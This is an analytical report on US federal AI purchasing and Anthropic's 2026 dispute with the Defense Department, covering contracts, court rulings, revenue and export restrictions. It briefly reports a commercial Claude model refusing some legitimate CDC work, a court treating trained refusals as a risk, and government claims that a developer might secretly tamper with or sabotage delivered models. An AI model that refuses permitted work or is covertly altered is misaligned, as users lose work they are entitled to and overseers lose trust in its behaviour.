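The actual agreement charges for usage instead of subscriptions, so employees who run agents all day could greatly change the result. The next table shows what OpenAI would earn at different levels of use, again with 2 million employees and a 50% discount.

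| Average monthly use per employee, at list price | Yearly revenue after discount | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $180 million | 0.4% |
| $50 | $600 million | 1.2% |
| $200 | $2.4 billion | 4.8% |
| $417 | $5 billion | 10% |

The average could rise even if most employees changed nothing. Forrester, a research firm, warned that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of costs (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). If 100,000 federal employees, one in twenty, each ran agents that used $2,000 of tokens a month at list price, OpenAI would earn $1.2 billion a year from them, nearly seven times the revenue from subscriptions for the whole workforce.

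However, private companies are adopting agents too, so the federal share of OpenAI's revenue will rise only if agencies' spending grows faster than other customers'. Federal budgets may also limit that growth. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and check their consumption regularly, since costs can grow quickly without controls.

### Whether OneGov pools buying power

GSA argues for OneGov on the grounds that agencies lose bargaining power when they buy separately. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said in August 2026 that fragmented buying leaves the government with higher prices and different contract terms, according to FedScoop. If she is right, a single negotiation should help the government obtain more than discounts.

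Pooling may not be the main reason prices fell. A price of $1 or $0.42 looks more like an introductory offer from companies competing for the same new customer than a volume discount, and Stanton herself described the first deals as a way for agencies to try the technology. The discounts that replaced them are smaller than the 70% to 90% that GSA advertises for OneGov's technology deals in general. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer these smaller discounts to state and local governments, whose purchases add nothing to federal buying power.

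A large buyer usually gets better terms by promising a large order or threatening to buy nothing. OneGov's new AI agreements set prices that GSA negotiated, but they don't promise any orders, and each agency can still choose another product. This suits agencies that want flexibility, but it leaves GSA with less to offer a developer in return for accepting a burdensome condition.

GSA has obtained some useful terms beyond price. OpenAI must give it data on usage and savings, accept a review after one year and honor "most-favored pricing protections", according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post summarizing GSA's documents. Such protections normally entitle a buyer to any lower price the seller gives a similar customer. The agreement also includes training and GSA's standard terms for protecting government data. The usage data could be especially valuable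 at the next renewal. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he wanted vendors to justify their prices with actual usage and costs.

None of the terms GSA has announced for the four products requires a developer to test a model for safety, share the results or delay a release. GSA has addressed model behavior in separate contract clauses. Some current and former officials worry that central agreements make it unclear which agency should hold a supplier to its contract, according to FedScoop. The same worry would apply to any safety condition GSA added.

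Central purchasing makes it easier for the government to carry out a threat to drop a vendor. GSA took Anthropic off the schedule for every agency with a single announcement in February 2026, although the court later made GSA reverse the decision. Anthropic was then charging $1, so the removal cost it little immediate OneGov revenue. Agencies now pay for usage, so the same step would cost Anthropic more each month as their use grows.

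Google and xAI are still at the earlier stage. When their prices expire in February and March 2027, GSA will be able to ask for conditions as well as discounts, but either company would lose little OneGov revenue from these products by refusing. GSA's bargaining power will come mainly from the paid sales the companies hope to make afterward.

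## Anthropic's loss of federal business in 2026

In February 2026 the government told Anthropic to accept a condition or lose all its federal business. Anthropic refused, and within days agencies across the government had cut it off. This is the closest episode to a direct test of the government's leverage over a frontier developer. By the third quarter, Anthropic still had not accepted the condition, and it was earning revenue at almost five times its February rate.

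### The negotiations

Anthropic sued over its exclusion, and the fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on August 27, 2026. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department also had access, through Anthropic's partners, to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The usage policy for the department was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision.

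In the fall of 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Starting on December 4, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. During those talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts.

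Amodei objected partly on technical grounds, writing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He would also designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from certain purchases. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production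 Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would imply that Claude was essential rather than a danger to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### The president's order and the agencies' response

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he allowed the Defense Department and other agencies six months to phase it out. Later that afternoon, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and a ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position on the two uses.

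Most agencies acted within a week:

- The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform.
- State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and to remove it as a subcontractor.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.
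- The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Homeland Security cut off their users' access.

Some agencies stopped using Claude before they knew what they would use instead. On March 2, HHS was still telling its staff to work out where they depended on Claude and what could replace it. A threat to stop buying is useful only if the buyer is willing to accept this kind of disruption, and the agencies were, at least when the president ordered it.

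The Defense Department kept negotiating after it announced the punishment. On March 4, the day after the date on Hegseth's formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

On March 26 the court issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the government from carrying out the president's order, the contractor ban and the designation while the case continued. The Defense Department could still drop Claude for other suppliers, and it kept moving its classified systems off Claude. GSA restored Anthropic's status in April and agreed on new prices in October. Anthropic therefore lost most of its defense work for the rest of the year but was shut out of civilian agencies much more briefly. The district court ruled largely for Anthropic in August, but a federal appeals court upheld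 the designation in September, as Nolan reported.

The president ordered a permanent end to all of Anthropic's federal business, but because of the injunction, the company lost only part of it for much of 2026. Its results for that year therefore don't show the effect of a complete and permanent loss.

### What Anthropic expected to lose

Anthropic's executives estimated the losses in court filings in March, according to a Reuters article carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts and subscriptions) from existing and expected Defense Department contracts. Anthropic had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from all its public-sector customers in 2026. Ramasamy warned that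 this revenue could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defense contractors also cut ties with Anthropic.

Anthropic made these projections while seeking an emergency injunction, which required it to show that it would suffer serious harm, so its executives had a reason to choose high estimates. The $150 million also included contracts that Anthropic expected but did not yet have. The department had recorded only about $2 million in obligations under Anthropic's 2025 award, so most of the $150 million must either have been coming through other agreements or not have arrived yet.

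However, one year's revenue may understate what Anthropic thought it was giving up, because a company deciding whether to refuse would also have considered later years. Ramasamy said that annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that Anthropic projected multiple billions of dollars from this business within five years. Growth that fast usually starts from a small base, and a five-year forecast in such a new market is little more than a guess.

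Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk, more than Ramasamy's $150 million. His estimate for the whole company was billions of dollars, but that included revenue from contractors and private customers who might leave, which is spillover rather than lost federal sales.

Anthropic also lost some federal business that would not have appeared under its name in spending records. A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration. According to Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, this eliminated more than $100 million in expected future sales. The partner had switched before the injunction, which did not require it to switch back.

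### Revenue before and after the order

Anthropic's annualized revenue was $14 billion on February 12, two weeks before the president's order, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). By May it had passed $47 billion, according to the company's funding announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualized. The next table compares these figures with the executives' estimates. Its figures for the end of 2025 and for March come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026).

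| Date | Annualized revenue | $150 million (defense) as a share | $500 million (public sector) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| March 3, 2026 | Over $19 billion | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The February percentages are probably too high because they compare Anthropic's expected public-sector sales for all of 2026 with what the whole company was earning near the start of the year. The third-quarter percentages may be too low because public-sector sales might have grown beyond $500 million without the dispute.

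Anthropic was growing fast enough to replace the lost revenue within days. Between February 12 and March 3, its annualized revenue rose by about $5 billion, or roughly $260 million a day. At that pace, it needed less than a day to add $150 million and about two days to add $500 million. Most of this growth came before the order, so the dispute can't have caused it.

Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic more that year than the government could. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third. Anthropic gave up more in one quarter to keep its prices competitive than it had expected to earn from all public-sector customers in a year. Its largest private customers were also far more important than the government. According to Sacra,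 the top five supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue, so they paid an average of about $710 million each.

The dispute may still have harmed Anthropic, since a loss of 1% or 2% is impossible to see in the totals when growth is this fast. A developer with flat sales would have noticed the same loss at once and might have had to cut spending.

Anthropic's prospectus gives a more direct measure of the government's share. Contracts with government agencies supply less than 1% of annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026), which relied on Reuters' account of the prospectus before Anthropic made it public. The figure fits the executives' projections, since $500 million is 0.7% of the third-quarter rate. But if "annual revenue" means the $4.6 billion for 2025, government contracts brought in less than $46 million.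 The category may include state and foreign governments, and it may leave out sales through cloud providers and contractors.

In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the president's order and the supply chain designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). If the company had already suffered such losses, describing them only as a possibility would risk misleading investors, so the wording suggests that any losses were not yet material seven months after the order.

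### Valuation and fundraising

In March, Rao had also warned that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in May that a significant loss of revenue or investment could make it hard for Anthropic to keep developing its models.

Investors kept funding Anthropic. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February, before the order, to $965 billion in late May, when investors put in another $65 billion. The company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, Nolan reported, which was almost 300 times the public-sector revenue it had expected for the year.

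The valuation did fall relative to revenue, from about 27 times annualized revenue in February to about 21 times in May and about 19 times in November. The November multiple is based on the $80 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic had reached by the end of October. Worry about the government might explain some of this decline, because investors pay less for revenue they consider risky. A simpler explanation is that investors expected growth to slow as the company got larger, which it did, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

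### Customers gained from the refusal

The refusal also brought Anthropic some new customers. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Defense Department, and some ChatGPT users objected. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, from the day before, according to data from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower (Lee, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, 2026). Claude replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store the same weekend (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). It also became the most popular free iPhone app in six other countries, including Germany and Canada (Invezz, *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash*, 2026).

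But most of Claude's rise in the App Store rankings came before the order. It ranked 131st in the US at the end of January, spent much of February around the top 20 and reached sixth place by the middle of the week of the deadline, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026). Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements in early February that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* dates the app's rise from then. News coverage of the dispute began weeks before the deadline and may also have helped. Similarweb, another company that tracks app use, cautioned that politics might not be the only cause of the jump in downloads. By mid-March, 9to5Mac was calling Claude's time at number one brief.

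Anthropic said at the time that daily signups were setting records, that its free users had increased by more than 60% since January and that paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of 2026. All three figures include people who would have signed up without the dispute, and free users cost the company money until they start paying.

To make up for $150 million in lost contracts, Anthropic would need 625,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. Making up for $500 million would take about 2.1 million. Nobody has published how many people subscribed because of the refusal. Gaining 625,000 subscribers is plausible for an app that led the charts in several countries, but many people who sign up in protest probably leave within a few months.

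App rankings are also a poor guide to how businesses reacted. Anthropic's sales to companies grew particularly fast that spring, according to Fortune (2026), but corporate buyers had reasons both to worry about the dispute and to admire the refusal. The overall spillover could have been positive or negative.

### What Anthropic changed

The government had some success before it made its threat. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions, hoping to get Claude onto GenAI.mil. This is what the leverage test predicts when a condition costs little. But the restrictions applied to only one customer, so dropping them did not change what Anthropic sold to anyone else.

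The president's order brought no further concessions from Anthropic on the two remaining restrictions. Nolan reported that the company and the department were still in open conflict over them in October, eight months later.

There is no sign that the dispute changed how Anthropic trains its models, and the department had not asked for such a change. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The department could have used Claude for a prohibited purpose without Anthropic knowing, but it demanded the legal right to use Claude for those purposes.

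When an agency did need a model to behave differently, Anthropic made arrangements for that agency. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), so Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Anthropic took the same approach on a larger scale with Claude Gov, whose monitoring system cannot intervene in what users do, while the commercial version's safeguards sometimes can.

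The loss of federal business did not slow Anthropic's releases either. In late May, three months after the order, the company released Claude Opus 4.8 and promised to make Mythos, a more powerful model, widely available within weeks. It briefly withdrew two models in June, but that was because of a Commerce Department export restriction unrelated to federal purchases.

Anthropic released Mythos in stages, the kind of caution some people hope federal purchasing could encourage. On April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, which would use Mythos to defend computer systems against attack. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and then gave some government partners access. No purchasing condition required this. The president had ordered agencies to buy nothing from Anthropic, and only the injunction kept his order from taking effect.

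### Why agencies wanted Mythos

About seven weeks after the president wrote that the government did not need Anthropic's technology, agencies were trying to get more of it. According to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos in April, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17, and Anthropic called the discussions productive.

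Anthropic committed substantial resources to securing critical software and did not charge its national security customers for them, so the work added little or nothing to its federal revenue. But it gave the company another source of bargaining power, because a customer loses leverage when it can't easily get a supplier's product elsewhere. Hegseth could tell Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors, but in April agencies evidently did not think any other vendor's model could fully replace Mythos.

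The government's interest also made its original threat less believable. If agencies return as soon as a developer has a better model, the developer can expect any exclusion to be short. The court concluded from the same facts that officials who truly feared that Anthropic might sabotage its software would not have wanted to work with it on Mythos.

### A condition that cost little to accept

The leverage test implies that, on federal revenue alone, Anthropic should have accepted the department's term, even though the company refused it. At Anthropic's gross margin of about 85%, $500 million in public-sector revenue would yield about $425 million in gross profit. Accepting the term would have required no testing, no new engineering and no delay to any model. The threat to cut Anthropic off from military contractors made refusal look even more expensive.

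Two explanations for Anthropic's refusal are probably both partly right. The first is that accepting would have cost more than it seems, because customers and employees might have left. The reaction against ChatGPT suggests that this risk was real, though Anthropic could not have known its size in advance. The second is that Anthropic was not deciding on money alone. It told the court that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its ownership structure makes this more plausible. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that can elect a majority of the board.

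The case is weaker evidence about safety conditions than it first appears, because the government wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Claude. If it had asked for more safety testing, Anthropic might well have agreed for less money, because testing fits the purpose it was defending. The public might also have reacted in the opposite way, since people who switched to Claude because Anthropic refused to loosen its rules would have had little reason to reward it for refusing to test its models.

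A long delay to a new model is different, because it would be expensive for any developer, whatever its principles. A two-month delay might cost Anthropic $2 billion, nearly five times the profit it stood to lose from the whole public sector. Nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that the government could secure such a delay by threatening a developer's federal sales.

The government's position in the lawsuit also made its future threats less effective, because the next developer will have reason to doubt that complying would protect it. The government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. The court took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms on February 27. Hegseth had told the company the opposite three days before the deadline, and Anthropic may have believed him.

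## The ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, and the June 2026 export restrictions

In 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's business in two ways that did not depend on how much it was buying from the company. In February Defense Secretary Hegseth barred military contractors from dealing with Anthropic. Until a court blocked it, the ban threatened the company with far larger losses than the canceled federal contracts did. Most of the revenue Anthropic feared losing that year came from private companies, not federal agencies. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both from all its customers.

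### What the contractor ban covered

Hegseth's social media post of February 27 barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

Those words covered far more than defense work. A company that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude even to answer emails from civilian customers. Amazon offers Claude on its cloud and also sells cloud services to the Defense Department, so on a literal reading it would have had to give up one of those businesses. Anthropic also rents much of its computing power from cloud companies with military contracts. Losing its computing suppliers could stop a developer from training its next model altogether, whereas losing sales reduces the money it has for training.

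The government soon backed away from the literal reading. In March, the Justice Department told a California court that contractors could keep using Claude for commercial customers and other agencies, according to an update from the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They could also use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the Department of War separately decided to forbid that. But Hegseth did not withdraw his post, and the government's lawyers refused to agree to an order blocking the ban, saying the department would "take action as needed".

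The ban could also have worked without legal force. The Northern District of California, which heard the case, pointed out that the department has broad freedom to choose its contractors. The department could have punished a company for keeping Claude by not giving that company new contracts. Several law firms advised contractors that it might be best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. A contractor with $50 million in defense work and a $200,000 Claude subscription would be unlikely to wait for a court ruling before dropping Claude.

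### The losses Anthropic predicted

Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, expected the government's measures to cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stayed in force. He thought Anthropic would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers whose business was tied to the Defense Department.

Even $2 billion, about the least that "multiple billions" can mean, is four times the $500 million that Anthropic expected from all its public-sector customers that year. A loss of that size could have changed the result of the leverage test. In early March Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $19 billion. If a two-month delay to a new model cost 2.5% of revenue, as in the earlier example, Anthropic would have lost $475 million. The public-sector business was worth about $425 million in gross profit, not quite enough to justify the delay. Losing $2 billion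 in revenue would have cost about $1.7 billion in gross profit, more than three times the cost of the delay.

So if the government could lawfully tell its contractors to drop a developer, it might get that developer to accept conditions that its own purchases could never secure. That depends on Rao's forecast being roughly right, and he made it while Anthropic was asking a judge for emergency relief.

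Anthropic's filings also described customers who had already reacted, including the partner whose switch on a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) project cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. The dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with banks, and another customer had halved a contract to $5 million.

These examples add up to about $285 million, roughly a seventh of $2 billion. Some of the money might have come in over several years, and a disrupted negotiation can still end in a sale. The FDA is a civilian agency, so the partner was presumably reacting to the president's order rather than the ban on military contractors. But these were only the reactions Anthropic could document within days, and it had reason to expect more. Over a hundred corporate customers had contacted the company to express fear or confusion about being associated with it, and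 investors had raised similar concerns.

Technology trade associations gave the court a similar account. They said their members were ending contracts and freezing partnerships, and that some had to rebuild products they sold to the government because Claude was part of them. A contractor that has paid to remove Claude from a product may not pay again to put it back, so some of these losses could outlast the ban.

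### Comparing the forecasts with reported revenue

In court, the government cited Anthropic's rapid growth as evidence that the measures had not damaged the company's reputation. Judge Rita Lin gave this argument little weight because that growth came after she had blocked the measures.

Her reasoning applies to the forecasts too. Rao predicted what would happen if the measures stayed in force, but Lin blocked them on March 26, after only 27 days, so Anthropic's results can't disprove his prediction. The results couldn't easily have confirmed it either, because $2 billion is only 6% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic recorded for the first nine months of 2026. A company growing that fast could lose 6% of its sales and still report a record year.

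The revenue figures are better evidence of the effect of a narrower measure. The Defense Department had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and the California injunction did not cover that designation, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. The designation stayed in force through the spring and summer and kept Claude out of the department's contracts and subcontracts. This exclusion may have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars, but the company's annualized revenue still rose from about $19 billion to $68 billion over the same period.

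That comparison has a weakness. Many contractors probably put off a decision because they knew that one court had blocked the broader measures and that another might still rule either way. If Anthropic had lost in both courts in March, more of them might have left.

### The two supply chain laws

Hegseth based his formal determination of March 3 on two statutes, and challenges to designations under them go to different courts. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, contesting one designation in the federal district court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

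The older statute, Section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military networks through foreign-made components. It lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. He can also exclude the supplier from technology the department buys to put into those systems. He can't use the statute to bar a company from other agencies, or to make contractors stop using it in work unrelated to those systems.

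The newer law, Section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers information technology and telecommunications generally, including products that merely contain some information technology. An agency can use it to deny a supplier contracts and to exclude the supplier from subcontracts for the agency's work. According to A&O Shearman, the agency can also decide that a contractor relying on an excluded supplier is not a "responsible source" for future awards.

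| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| What it covers | National security systems and technology bought for them | Most information technology an agency buys, directly or through contractors |
| Whose actions count as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
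| Court decision | Designation set aside, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

Both laws require an official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They concern technology used in the government's own work, and neither lets an agency decide what software a contractor uses to serve its private customers.

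### The California ruling

The ban on contractors was the easiest part of the case for Judge Lin, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it and no longer defended it. The government argued instead that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no power to order such a ban. Lin replied that a cabinet secretary had issued the order in unqualified terms and that companies had every reason to take it seriously.

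She also set aside the Section 3252 designation. She read the law as covering adversaries who secretly tamper with a system, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms. The department had first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but it dropped this claim after Anthropic explained that it can't access a model once the department has installed it. The department then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future model before delivering it. But the department and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before deploying it, and the department offered no evidence that these tests would miss such tampering.

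The department also failed to follow required procedures. Its own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. He dated it one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result. The statute also requires the letters to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, but they did not discuss any.

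On the constitutional claims, the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his authority, as well as some claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

### Sovereign power and contractual power

Lin's ruling is most useful for judging the government's leverage where it considers whether the government was acting as a customer or using sovereign power. When the government employs people or buys things, it has some of the freedom of a private employer or customer. If it ends a contract over something the contractor said, courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's practical needs. When it regulates or punishes people who are not working for it, it is using sovereign power,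 and courts defer to it much less.

Lin held that the measures against Anthropic went well beyond the contractual power to decline or end a contract. The president had permanently barred the company from business with every agency, and Hegseth had ordered what she called a "secondary boycott", in which a customer pushes third parties to shun its target. Both men had also set out to make a public example of Anthropic, which she considered a form of regulation because it deters other companies. The government's lawyer agreed that the more lenient standard applies only to keeping or ending contracts. Lin added that Anthropic would have won under that standard too.

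Her distinction roughly matches the two kinds of business a developer can lose by refusing. The government can withhold its own business, within the ordinary purchasing rules. It can't create spillover by ordering other companies to stop buying unless a law gives it that power. Some customers may leave anyway, because they are nervous or want to stay on good terms with the government.

The ruling does not prevent agencies from attaching conditions to their purchases. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and her order allows it to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. An agency would be acting as a customer if it required safety testing in its contracts and stopped buying from a developer that refused, but it would face the same legal problem as Hegseth if it told every company it dealt with to delete that developer's software.

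### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets vital technology during an active conflict.

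The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The outcome depended largely on the meaning of a few verbs in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that these words imply hostile intent because they follow "sabotage" in the statute. The majority gave them neutral dictionary meanings, under which to manipulate something is only to arrange or control it skillfully. It concluded that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, had filed a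 brief on Anthropic's side.

The majority relied partly on how Anthropic trains its models. The company builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from carrying out government users' requests. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the department to use Claude in a military operation overseas. Katsas thought this left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

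Judge Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. The refusals she discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix them. The dispute about an operation amounted to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had since assured the department that he had no objection to that use.

The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. It found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision. The 2018 law allows an agency to act first and give notice afterward when there is an urgent national security need.

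Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as a defense against "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception, which is close to Lin's reading of the older law. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable would count as a risk. CCIA agreed and called the law as now interpreted a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement".

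Henderson's warning applies to model training because frontier developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. If an agency can treat a trained refusal as a supply chain risk, it can exclude a developer for how it trains its models as well as for the wording of a contract. This would push developers to remove restrictions for government users, but they can do that in a government-only version, as Anthropic had largely done with Claude Gov, without changing the models they sell to everyone else.

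The ruling is less useful to an agency that wants a developer to be more cautious. A developer that won't share its test results or delay a release has not altered how its product works, so even the majority's broad definition might not cover the refusal. The agency could still decline to buy under its ordinary purchasing powers, but it probably could not use Section 4713 to keep the developer's models out of its contractors' work.

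### Where the rulings left Anthropic

The two decisions can both stand because they concern different laws. Together they removed the general ban on contractors but left Claude excluded from Defense Department contracts and subcontracts, while civilian agencies could keep buying it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are limited evidence, but the split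 among the judges makes a rehearing more plausible.

In California, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The exclusion applies only to work for the Defense Department, but contractors may stop using Claude for other work too. In October lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company with both military and private customers would otherwise have to keep Claude out of its military work and prove on request that it had done so. Many companies would find it simpler to use a different model for everything.

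Suppose a contractor spends $1 million a year on Claude, of which $200,000 is for defense work. The exclusion costs Anthropic $200,000 if the contractor separates the two uses, and $1 million if it drops Claude entirely. A lawful exclusion can therefore cost Anthropic some of the non-defense business that Hegseth tried to cut off. Anthropic's annualized revenue was still rising at the end of October, five weeks after the ruling, but large companies usually take longer than that to replace software, so it is too early to say how many will drop Claude.

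### The export restrictions of June 2026

In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from all customers, including those in the United States. The withdrawal was brief, and the government later lifted the restrictions.

A limit on exports can also cut off Americans' access to a model. A developer that offers a model over the internet can't easily tell which of its users are foreign, and US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. A company with millions of accounts could not check every user's nationality overnight, so switching the model off for everyone may be the only quick way to be sure of complying.

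The export restrictions affected Anthropic's customers far more than the government's boycott had. When agencies stopped using Claude in February and March, banks and hospitals could still buy the same models, and Anthropic kept releasing new ones. After the Commerce Department acted, nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 until Anthropic brought them back.

A withdrawal can also become expensive much faster than a lost contract. Anthropic earned roughly $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. If losing two models cut that by 25%, it would lose about $32 million a day. Five days would then cost more than the $150 million in yearly defense business it had expected to lose, and sixteen days would cost more than its expected yearly revenue from the whole public sector. The 25% is an assumption, and the true share would have been lower if most customers switched to older Claude models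 while they waited.

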